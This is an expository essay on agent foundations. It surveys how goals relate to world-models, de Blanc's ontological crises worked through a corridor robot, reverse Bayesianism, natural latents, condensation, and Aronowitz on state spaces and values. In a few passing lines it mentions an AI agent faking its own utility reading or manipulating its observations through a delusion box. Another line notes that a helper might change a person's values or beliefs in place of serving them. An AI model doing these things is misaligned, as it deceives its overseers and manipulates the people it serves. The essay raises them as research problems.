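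With a weaker preference of 0.7 to 0.3, the picture scores 0.36 and the repair 0.03, so the robot does the repair. But it does so because it is curious whether the repair will work, not because it cares whether the lamp is lit. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent leaves the delusion box alone for a similar reason.

The alternative is to place *g* on hidden states. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* then measures how bad a policy is by the KL divergence between the states the agent predicts and those it prefers. With the same 0.99 and 0.01, now applied to the lamp itself, the picture scores 4.61 and the repair 0.43, so the robot does the repair. Published agents use several versions:

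- *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives equal preference to every combination of location and energy, except that zero energy gets a low probability. Its agent wants to avoid running out of energy and is otherwise indifferent.
- *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) places preferences on belief states and observations together, and lets them depend on the previous state and action.

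Moving *g* to hidden states brings back Hibbard's difficulty. If the agent learned those states itself, someone still has to find the one that represents the lamp.

An agent that tries to match a goal distribution can also prefer a less reliable action to a more reliable one. Suppose a designer gives a lit lamp a goal probability of 0.8 to express a moderate preference for it. A repair that works four times in five matches this distribution exactly and scores 0, while a repair that always works scores 0.22. Lower scores are better, so the robot prefers the less reliable repair. This violates the independence axiom, since an agent that prefers light to darkness should not prefer a mixture of the two to light. The problem shrinks as the goal distribution becomes more extreme. At 0.99, the perfect repair scores 0.01 and the unreliable one 0.43.

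### Goal-models

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo takes from this tradition the idea that goals and beliefs are the same kind of thing. He proposes that intelligent agents have goal-models, which resemble world-models but represent how the agent wants the world to be. This lets him speak of moving "towards" a goal, which makes little sense if a goal is only a list of scores.

Ngo is dissatisfied with the usual definition of a world-model as something that generates predictions of observations. He compares it to defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which is true but leaves out the bargaining that produces them. He suspects that a world-model consists of many partial models that sometimes conflict, and that the important question is how they produce a single prediction. He admits that the idea is still undeveloped and that he doesn't know what a world-model is.

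Ngo criticizes utility functions as "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually by a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. An architect's vision of a great cathedral is instead local and deep. She knows how each part should fit with the others, but may be unable to say how far a given building falls short, or which of two gambles between cathedrals she would take. Ngo compares her to a rocket that keeps correcting its course without ever calculating how bad it would be to miss on either side.

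This describes skilled work well, but an architect choosing between a risky plan and a safe one faces the left-or-right case again, and a vision of the ideal won't settle the choice. Ngo accepts that agents far from their goals have to choose between plans, as a school student who wants to run a large company must. He suggests that they choose the plans that best fit their idea of who they are, but they then face the same problem when comparing how well each plan fits.

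A reader's comment on *On Goal-Models* describes a simple system that acts without a utility function: the decision transformer, a model trained to predict records of behaviour, such as games played by many players. To make it act, we tell it to assume that the player wins and then carry out the moves it predicts. This takes little compute and works fairly well, but it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose that nine in ten people with a broken lamp tap it, which works 30 per cent of the time, and the rest replace the bulb, which works 80 per cent of the time. Of those who end up with a lit lamp, 77 per cent tapped it. A robot that predicts what a successful person did will therefore usually tap the lamp, even though replacing the bulb works far more often in its records.

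## A robot in a longer corridor and aims that must be translated

An agent can care about a lamp only if its model has some way to represent the lamp. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, its aim may refer to states that the new model doesn't contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. (An ontology is the stock of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world.)

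De Blanc describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It works out the temperature from the movement of atoms. In quantum physics atoms are not clearly defined objects, and a quantum model may not mention them at all. If the agent adopts such a model, it can't evaluate any state until it has translated its aim into the model's terms.

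An agent whose aim concerns only its observations avoids the problem, because its possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent may manipulate its observations, as with the delusion box. An agent that never changes its model would also avoid the problem, but it wouldn't be very capable. The remaining option is for the designer to write a utility function for a simple model that people understand, and to give the agent a method for translating that function to other models.

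### A corridor with a fifth square

A robot believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. Its sensor shows "left end", "neither end" or "right end", so the second and third squares look the same. It wants to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other squares have 0. The robot then discovers that the corridor has five squares. For example, it might start at the left end, move right three times and still see "neither end".

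The squares are hidden states because the robot observes only the sensor's reading. De Blanc describes each model with a transition matrix for each action, which gives the probability of each next square, and an output matrix, which gives the probability of each reading. The first four rows of the table are the old model's transition matrix *T*₀ for moving right, and the last three rows are its output matrix *A*₀.

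| | On first square | On second square | On third square | On fourth square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to first square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves to second square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves to third square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves to fourth square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sees "left end" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sees "neither end" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sees "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, a robot on the third square sees "neither end", and if it moves right it will reach the fourth. The new model has the same kind of matrices, with five columns.

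De Blanc translates the aim with a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning that it gives each new square a probability of corresponding to each old one. The utility of a new square *s* is then the average utility of the old squares *o* it maps to:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_o \varphi(o\mid s)\,U_0(o).$$

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. φ should match their states one to one if the models have the same structure, and come close to doing so if their structures are nearly the same.

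To make this precise, he asks that each model be able to simulate the other. The old model simulates a move in the new one in three steps. The robot uses φ to translate its new square into old squares, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with a second map, ψ. (De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The readings should match too, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the KL divergence, summed over the columns, and looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

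$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where *x* runs over the two actions.

His program started from random maps and kept making small improvements until it found no more. The best result from ten runs was this matrix for φ:

| | New first | New second | New third | New fourth | New fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
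| Old first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old second | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old third | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one, the new second square maps to the old second, and the new fourth maps to the old third. The new middle square is about equally likely to map to the old second or the old third. Since only the old fourth square had any utility, the new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the bottom row of the matrix. The robot still heads for the right end, as de Blanc's intuition says it should.

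The map preserves readings better than movement. For readings, *A*₀φ equals *A*₁ apart from rounding. For movement, the match is worse. When the robot moves right from the new second square, it reaches the new third. In the simulation, it goes from the old second square to the old third, which ψ translates as the new fourth square with probability 0.715 and the new third with only 0.283. De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but a robot on the new middle square has only a 0.276 chance of being translated back to that square. The translation still preserves the aim because the aim doesn't depend on the middle of the corridor.

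### An aim for the third square

The same matrix gives stranger results for other aims.

| Aim in the old corridor | Old utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand on the third square | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
| Be as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

A robot that wanted the old third square now goes to the fourth. This may be right if the designer wanted it to stand one step from the right-hand wall, perhaps to leave room for a door, but it is wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from the left-hand wall, next to a socket. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, so the utility function couldn't record which one the designer meant.

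The figure 0.496 is also hard to justify. It means the robot values standing on the new third square as much as a 49.6 per cent chance of standing on the fourth. Neither the designer nor the robot had that preference. The figure comes from how the program balanced its errors in simulating movement.

The third aim keeps its order, but the robot's attitude to risk changes. On the old second square, the robot was indifferent between staying and an even chance of moving one square left or right, because both were worth 1. In the new corridor, the gamble is worth only about 0.75, so it refuses the gamble.

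De Blanc requires that names make no difference, so if the designer had labelled the third square "next to the socket", the method would ignore the label, because it affects neither the robot's movements nor its readings. Yet the designer may care about that square precisely because it is next to the socket. Even in this small example, the search also found several local optima, or solutions that no small change could improve. A robot that stopped at a different one could end up with a different aim.

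Larger models make the search impractical. In the corridor, φ has 20 entries, but a model with 20 on–off features has about a million states, and a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said he meant it as a starting point. He left open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, or when the two models use time steps of different lengths.

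### Keeping the old states or valuing events

The robot could instead keep its old states and learn finer detail within them. If it divides the old third square in two, the new third and fourth squares both count as "the third square" and both get a utility of 1. If it divides the old second square, only the new fourth square gets 1. The aim stays well defined either way, but it depends on which square the robot divides.

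This approach works better for a corridor than for a change of physics, because dividing classical states more finely doesn't produce quantum ones. An agent that can't leave its old ontology may have to explain new evidence awkwardly and may predict badly. Its utility function will still apply to its states, but those states may no longer correspond to what the designer cared about.

Another option is to start with preferences over high-level events, as Abram Demski does in his case against utility over complete worlds. "The robot is at the right end" is an event in both models, so the robot can keep its value without a map between the models. The third square is harder because "two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" were the same event in the old corridor, and the robot had no reason to value them differently. In the new corridor they are different events, so the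 robot still has to decide which one it cares about.

De Blanc suggests the related idea of using a single large model, giving utilities to only some of its states and having the agent generalise to the rest. He doesn't say how the agent should generalise.

### Beliefs about newly discovered states

Decision theorists have studied a similar problem, mostly as a problem about belief. Savage's theorem assumes that the agent already has a complete list of states and consequences. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) extends the theory to agents whose lists grow.

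Ordinary Bayesian updating rules out possibilities and shares their probability among the rest. Reverse Bayesianism covers the addition of possibilities. It requires the probabilities of the old states to keep their proportions:

$$\frac{P_1(s)}{P_1(t)}=\frac{P_0(s)}{P_0(t)}\quad\text{for any old states } s \text{ and } t \text{ with } P_0(t)>0.$$

Suppose the robot's sensor is off, and it gives the four squares probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It then learns of a fifth square and gives it 0.2. The old squares share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportions, so they get 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new square should get.

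The economist Evan Piermont, in *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), distinguishes two ways awareness can grow. Expansion adds states outside the old list, as in the calculation above. Refinement divides old states more finely. If the robot decides that its old third square was really two squares, those two share the old probability of 0.2 and the others keep theirs. The discovery that the corridor has five squares could be either an expansion or a refinement, so the robot has to decide how the old and new models correspond before it can apply the rule.

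For preferences, Karni and Vierø add an axiom called invariant risk preferences, under which the agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts it is considering. An agent that learns of new consequences therefore keeps its old utilities, apart from their zero and scale, and only has to assign utilities to the new ones. This is reasonable when the agent can still recognise the old consequences. But de Blanc's agent can't tell which states in its new quantum model have the temperature it wanted, so applying the axiom would presuppose the translation it needs to find.

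In the working-paper version, Karni and Vierø also distinguish new acts and new consequences from new links between known acts and known consequences. A new link leads the agent to treat as possible an event it had considered impossible.

The rule can fail when someone else controls what the agent discovers. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises this objection and avoids it by applying the rule only to possibilities that the agent can't rule out once it knows more. For example, a car buyer may never have thought about rust until the seller mentions it. The buyer may also learn something about the engine from the seller's decision to mention rust, and would then have good reason to change the proportions among the old possibilities.

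The first version of the theory also describes agents who never expect to discover anything. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø later extended it to agents who know that their lists may be incomplete.

### When the agent is wrong about causes

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies similar ideas to causal models. The agent assigns probabilities to several sets of equations, each of which specifies how some variables determine others. It acts by setting certain variables and then observes the results. It also has fallback beliefs for evidence that all its current models rule out.

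In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty leads people to hunt cobras, which reduces their number. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras for the money, many escape, and his actual utility is −5. Since his model can't explain this, he falls back on one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

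In another example, members of an imaginary tribe pray before every sunrise because they believe the sun won't rise otherwise. They never skip a prayer, so they never see evidence against their model. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action given the agent's beliefs produces no evidence that would change those beliefs. De Blanc's robot could end up in one too. If it starts at the right end of the corridor, it has no reason to leave, and nothing it sees there contradicts the four-square model.

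Halpern and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, an agent whose fallback models include the true one always reaches a steady state, though its beliefs may still be false. But if chance is involved, the agent may never settle. Suppose it believes that one of two levers pays out 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay out 50 per cent of the time. Whichever lever it pulls for long enough comes to look like the worse one, so it keeps switching for ever.

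They also consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. It can't describe what it is missing, but it gives each action a probability of producing a surprise and gives surprises in general a value. Suppose an unfamiliar action is worth 5 if nothing surprising happens, and has a 0.1 chance of a surprise worth 20. The action is then worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The agent tries it if the best familiar action is worth 6, but not if the best familiar action is worth 7.

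None of these agents loses its aim when its model changes, because utility is a variable in every model they consider. Halpern and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that an agent can always observe its own utility. De Blanc's robot has no reading of its utility, and if a designer added one, the robot might fake it.

### A helper with a different model

Two agents with different models face the same difficulty when one tries to help the other. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, describes it in *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose a woman wants a stranger in another country to be happy. The stranger's happiness is a latent variable in her model, since she can't observe it directly and may never learn anything about it. But she wants the stranger to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are.

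An AI system that wants to help her has to find something in its own model that corresponds to this variable. If it uses her model, it inherits her mistakes and may predict badly, but its own model may lack the things she cares about. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. A better model has no ghosts, so the helper has nothing to improve. A tree is an easier case. Looking at one tree tells you a good deal about others, so even a mind very unlike ours would have a reason to represent that pattern.

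The helper can't solve the problem by asking her. If it shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them, she may miss a massacre that never reached the news. The helper might then conclude that she objects only to massacres she hears about. If it asks her to rank its actions instead, she may be unable to predict their effects, and some may not fit into her model at all. Wentworth's example is explaining genetic engineering to someone from before modern times. The helper also learns little from her behaviour, because none of her choices affects the stranger.

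Demski separates several problems that are easy to run together here:

- The woman can't examine a whole world, so her actual judgements may differ from those she would make with more time and knowledge. Someone has to specify what those better judgements would be.
- Her behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and values, as in the left-or-right case.
- The helper's model may have no variable for something she values, even if the helper knows exactly what her values are.
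- The helper could aim at "whatever she values" before it knows what that is, but someone still has to define this aim precisely enough to build it in.
- A helper with that aim might find it easier to change her values than to satisfy them.

Only the third is a problem of translation. Demski illustrates it with depression, which people often treat as a single hidden condition but many psychologists regard as a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. A helper with the psychologists' model might understand the symptoms well yet have no variable called "depression". If the woman wants to be rid of her depression, the helper shouldn't simply convince her that it has gone. It also shouldn't return to her cruder model, because that would make its treatment worse.

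Demski proposes that the helper use whichever model the woman would trust to track what she cares about. She might trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of her depression over her own, even if she couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory. This addresses her limited knowledge as well as the mismatch between models. But it relies on her ability to tell which models deserve her trust, and an AI system may be much harder to assess than a psychiatrist.

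### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The agents may use different latent variables, but each latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once the latent is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.

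*Elementary condensation* (2026), by Kirchner, gives an example of this. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word of a short text is then chosen at random from two words on that topic ("cat" and "dog" for animals, "hammer" and "saw" for tools). Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the first two words, and let Alice's latent be the topic. This latent satisfies mediation, because anyone who knows the topic learns nothing about the second word from the first. It also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, because either word alone reveals the topic.

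Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Each word determines the topic, so the topic is information that the two words share. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so it accounts for everything the words share, and it must therefore determine the topic.
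2. Suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob might use the first word itself as his latent, since this satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's latent must then be a function of the first word. Bob might equally use the second word, so her latent must be a function of that word too. This is redundancy.

If Alice used the first word as her latent, Bob's latent might not determine it. He might track only the topic, which doesn't determine whether the word was "cat" or "dog". But if both agents use natural latents for the same observables, each latent determines the other.

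Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for errors. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually give the same majority, but may differ if the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely at first, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

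The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is another approximate natural latent. Any reasonably large region gives nearly the same estimate of it, and the details of distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. This offers some hope for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, since a model that accounts for how separate regions of the gas are related must come close to determining the temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms.

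Some connections have no natural latent. Suppose the stranger is equally likely to be happy or unhappy, and two witnesses each report this correctly eight times in ten. The stranger's happiness explains why their reports tend to agree, so it satisfies mediation. But a single report leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the stranger is happy, so redundancy fails badly. With two groups of a hundred independent witnesses, either group's majority would leave almost no uncertainty, and happiness would be very close to a natural latent. The guarantee therefore works best for things that leave plenty of evidence in more than one place, unlike the happiness of someone who hides it from everybody.

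The guarantee also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the chosen observables. De Blanc's robot changed its model because the old one made wrong predictions, so the theorem could apply only to a part of the robot's experience where the two models' predictions agree.

Wentworth and Lorell point to some evidence that concepts often translate. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things the words might refer to. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. But the agents can't learn from the theorem which variables correspond. Levine calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express.

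### Condensation

Natural latents concern one concept at a time, while condensation, a theory by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, covers whole systems of concepts. Demski introduces it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk, where a clerk looks up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. A good set of notebooks minimizes the total text the clerk fetches, whichever questions the visitor asks.

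Kirchner applies this to three words on a random topic. The topic carries one bit of information, and each word carries another because it is one of two words on that topic. The table compares three ways to file this information by how many bits a clerk must fetch.

| Filing system | First word | First two words | Last two words | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full record of each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
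| Topic filed once for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed once for the last two words only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The first system stores the topic three times, so the clerk reads it more than once whenever a visitor asks about several words. In the third system, the notebook for the first word has to repeat the topic. With the second system, the clerk always reads the least possible amount, which is the entropy of the answers. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation.

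His main result is that two systems that both come close to perfectly condensing the same data must approximately correspond. At each level, the information that a group of variables shares in one system, together with everything filed above it, nearly determines the same information in the other. Two agents who organise their knowledge well enough for answering questions will therefore have similar concepts. Gillen and Chiang show in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. A natural latent becomes a notebook with every tag, and each observable's details go into their own notebook.

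They also explain that perfect condensation requires any single observation to determine every latent that contributes both to it and to other observations, much as one word reveals the topic. The latents must also satisfy certain independence conditions. In one of their examples, points on a plane fall into clusters, and a single point gives a fairly accurate estimate of its cluster's centre.

Some data can't be condensed well. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a light comes on if the coins match. Knowing one of the three results doesn't help predict either of the others, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook, and the clerk needs three separate notebooks of one bit each. But any two results determine the third, so all three together contain only two bits. When a visitor asks about all of them, the clerk reads one bit more than necessary.

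Demski adds that condensation counts only the effort of fetching information and ignores the effort of computing with it. The rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag is also hard to justify as a description of how minds work, but the results depend on it.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), a survey of open problems, Eisenstat asks for conditions loose enough to cover interesting data but strict enough to ensure that concepts correspond. His simplest example of nearly perfect condensation involves observations that combine rolls of several biased dice, and he would like less artificial examples. Visual scenes are difficult because concepts at similar scales get mixed up. For example, we may need to see a tree's branches to work out its shape, so information about the tree is hard to store separately from information about its branches.

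In another of his examples, a random walk, a few variables in one good system together determine each variable in another, so the two systems don't match one to one. A helper there might have to track several of its own variables to serve a person who cares about just one of hers.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on this group of ideas. Experiments have only begun. Kirchner computed condensation scores for features taken from small language models, including GPT-2 small, and compared three ways to extract them. A sparse autoencoder looks for many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Principal component analysis looks for the directions in which the network's activity varies most. The third method used random directions as a control.

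On artificial data with seven shared concepts built in, the autoencoder's features achieved 86 per cent of the best possible improvement. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again came first and the random directions last. When the shared information was which of 50 words came first in a list, principal component analysis did best. With only four yes-or-no features, broad divisions of the 50 words carried more information than features that each picked out a single word.

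These results suggest that the score can be used to tell better features from worse ones. Kirchner did not test whether two systems with good scores contain the same concepts, which is the claim that matters most to a helper.

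## A lapsed believer's lunch and how aims shape the states

In the corridor, the robot's states changed and its aim had to change with them. An agent's aims can also shape its states, because an agent with limited memory can't keep every distinction, and its aims affect which ones it keeps. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now sees no point in separating meat from dairy, and her feelings agree with her opinions. But she still counts days from sunset to sunset and plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?"

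The question she asks herself can change what she eats. Suppose chicken is worth 6 to her, a cheese salad 5, and chicken in yoghurt sauce 8. If she asks "meat or dairy?", she thinks of only the first two and has the chicken. If she had asked "spicy or mild?", she might have thought of the yoghurt sauce. A believer with the same tastes, for whom breaking the rule would subtract 10 from a meal's worth, has the chicken too.

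Aronowitz uses the term "state space" for the division of situations and actions that an agent plans with. In a casino bet, the state space is largely given, but someone planning tomorrow has to choose between questions such as "work or relax?" and "stay at home or go out?" Having a concept doesn't guarantee using it in planning, since a person can know what tennis is and never ask whether to play it.

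### Values outside the reward signal

Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly values her old religious life, and that the way she divides up lunch is part of that valuing. The opposing view is that an agent's values are its rewards and the estimates it computes from them. Reinforcement learning makes this view easy to state, because the agent receives rewards regardless of how it represents its situation. Masha's values would then be wholly secular, and her state space merely out of date.

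The argument against it runs as follows:

1. People's state spaces carry information about their values that nobody could derive from their current rewards.
2. This extra information has intelligible causes, such as a person's history or culture, so it isn't just noise.
3. If state spaces only reflected current rewards, neither of these things would be true.
4. The best explanation is that state spaces are themselves part of how people value things.

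The evidence comes mainly from research on how people divide experience into events. In a typical experiment, people watch a video and press a key whenever they think a new event begins. They largely agree on where the boundaries fall, sometimes across cultures, and tend to mark one when the place changes or something surprising happens. These boundaries also affect memory. A cue helps people recall things from the same event better than things from across a boundary, even when the same amount of time separates them from the cue.

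Some boundaries depend on language. Aronowitz cites a 2018 experiment in which Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim compared native speakers of French and German. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, as in Anna "comes in and goes up the stairs", while German speakers tend to cover both movements with one verb. The French speakers were also more likely to press the key at changes of direction, which the German speakers did not mark.

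Masha's division comes from her own past. Aronowitz found no experiments that test whether people's past values persist in their present state space, and infers the effect from two findings about memory. People store event boundaries in memory, and stored memories often fail to update when new information arrives. Masha also has good reason not to update at once. If she replaced her state space every time her values changed, she would have to translate everything she knew into the new one, and perhaps back again if she returned to her faith.

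### When the division only reflects the aim

The rival explanation is that an agent's state space suits its aims in the way a tool suits a job. Aronowitz makes this precise with a formula from the cognitive scientist Mark Ho and colleagues, which gives each representation *c* a value:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-C(c).$$

Here π<sub>c</sub> is the best plan the agent can make using *c*, *U*(π<sub>c</sub>) is the expected utility of carrying out that plan, and *C*(*c*) is the effort of thinking with *c*.

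One of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, is buying windows and wants to protect birds. Suppose a clear window kills ten birds a year with a single pane and nine with a double pane, while a visible coating lowers these numbers to two and one. The shop stocks equal numbers of single-pane and double-pane windows, three-quarters of each kind are clear, and it picks at random among the windows that fit the order. For Hamza, considering each question is as bad as one bird dying.

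| Hamza asks about | Best order | Birds killed | Cost of thinking | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panes | double | 7 | 1 | −8 |
| Coating | coated | 1.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Both | double and coated | 1 | 2 | −3 |

Hamza should ask only about the coating, but a buyer who wanted to save on heating would do better to ask about the panes. So if we know the stock and how much effort thinking takes, we can learn something about a buyer's aim from the questions they ask.

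Aronowitz gives a similar example with three artificial agents that work in the same hedge mazes. One trims the hedges and needs to represent their length and height. Another finds its way out and needs only a floor plan. The third clears the paths and needs the position and weight of each obstacle. Someone who saw only the three state spaces could guess which agent each belonged to. But the designer chose each state space to suit a reward, so anyone who knows the reward and the mazes learns nothing more about the agent's values from the state space. Aronowitz accepts that these agents' state spaces only reflect their values, and argues that people are different because their state spaces have other sources.

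### From informative to part of valuing

The experiments on events show that something other than current reward shapes how people divide up what they see. They don't show that these divisions reflect people's values, and the first step of the argument depends on this. When French speakers press a key as Anna turns towards the stairs, their key presses reflect their language, and they don't necessarily care more about turns. Masha's division does reflect her values, but her case is imaginary, so it isn't evidence about real people.

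Even in her case, showing that the division doesn't reflect her current rewards doesn't rule out that it only records what she used to value. Such a record could still guide her without being a way of valuing those things now.

One test is to offer her the chicken in yoghurt sauce. If she takes it happily, her old question had only hidden a lunch she prefers, and she may well call the question a bad habit. If she hesitates, she still minds mixing meat and dairy. But the reward theory can explain this too, because the dish is less rewarding to her than its taste alone would suggest. We don't have to count the division itself as a value in either case.

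Aronowitz has a better argument, based on attention, which draws on the philosopher Jeffrey Seidman. Part of caring about someone is noticing what affects them. A man who always helps his friend when reminded, but never thinks of the friend when making plans, seems to care less than a man who does. Similarly, Hamza knows that coatings matter more than panes but plans his purchase around panes. If he keeps doing this, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds, whereas under the reward theory he values them fully but plans badly.

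The two views also differ on what Hamza should do. On the reward theory, he should change his questions. On Aronowitz's view, he could instead make his values coherent by caring less about birds. In a reversed example, Zaid doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of planning around them. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, though not necessarily a decisive one, and is unsure whether others will find this intuitive.

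A division shows what makes a difference to someone but not which way their preference goes. A brother who hated birds could have taught Zaid to sort windows by their danger to birds. Zaid's state space would be the same, so it can't be what gives him a reason to protect birds. The question "Meat or dairy?" would likewise be useful to someone who can't digest milk. A division therefore needs a separate ranking before it amounts to a preference, although it can still be part of caring in the sense that involves attention.

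Aronowitz applies the argument only to non-ideal agents. It depends on the effort of thinking and remembering, which gives people a reason to keep a state space after their aims have changed. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best division into states afresh for each choice, so it would never keep an old one. In Jeffrey's theory, the division makes no difference to the value of an act anyway.

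### States made from the goal

Amir and colleagues go further and define an agent's states by its goal. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century, who argued that people put different things under one concept because those things serve the same purpose. For example, thirsty people group various objects as cups because they can drink from all of them.

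A goal, as in Bowling and colleagues' account of aims, is a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, or "experiences", so the theory doesn't need the reward hypothesis. Two distributions are equivalent if each is at least as good as the other. A telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a class of equivalent distributions. The agent's whole set of states is therefore

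$$\mathcal S_g=\Delta(\mathcal H)/\!\sim_g,$$

where Δ(ℋ) is the set of all distributions over experiences and ∼<sub>g</sub> means "equally good for the goal *g*".

Suppose a man can walk to the park by six routes. If he only wants to get there, all six are equally good and belong to one telic state. If he also wants coffee on the way, they fall into two states, one for the routes that pass his café and one for those that don't.

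The theory also measures how far a policy is from a desired state. This telic distance is the smallest KL divergence between any distribution in that state and the distribution the policy produces. Suppose two of the six routes pass the café and the man picks a route at random. His distance from "certain to pass the café" is −log(1/3) = 1.10. If he learns to pass the café half the time, the distance falls to 0.69, and it reaches zero when he always passes it. The agent learns by adjusting its policy in the direction that shortens this distance fastest.

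The theory reverses the usual order, in which an agent first has states and then ranks them. But the man can prefer the café routes only if he can already tell which routes pass the café. His goal groups experiences he can distinguish, but it doesn't give him the ability to distinguish them. Amir and colleagues also assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which predicts its next observation from its history, and they leave aside how the agent learns this model. The telic states therefore still depend on an ordinary world-model.

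Another problem arises when Amir and colleagues allow for agents that can't detect small differences. They treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of a desired outcome differ by no more than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a 50 per cent chance of coffee is equivalent to 58 per cent, and 58 is equivalent to 66, but 50 is not equivalent to 66. The definition of a telic state requires distributions to sort into separate classes, and these don't. The fixed cut-offs used in the paper's worked example avoid the problem, but someone has to choose where to put them.

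Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, applied the theory to data from rats choosing between two wells after smelling an odour. The wells differed in how much sugary liquid they gave and how soon. The researchers found the goal that best fitted each rat's choices, described by the weights it gave to large against small amounts, short against long delays, and right against left. The rats' fitted goals put more weight on large amounts and short delays than those fitted to simulated rats that chose at random. One rat's reaction times also varied with its estimated telic state. These results show that the method can detect sensible preferences, but not that the rats built their states from their goals, since a rat with an ordinary map of the task could make the same choices.

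### When the goal changes

An agent can reuse what it learned for a new goal only if it kept distinctions that its old goal didn't need. A man who has walked to the park for years may start to want coffee. If he remembers the streets, he can sort his old routes into those that pass a café and those that don't without leaving the house. If he remembers only that every route reaches the park, he has to walk them again to find a café. Masha's outdated state space keeps such a distinction, so if she became religious again, she would already be dividing up her meals in the right way.

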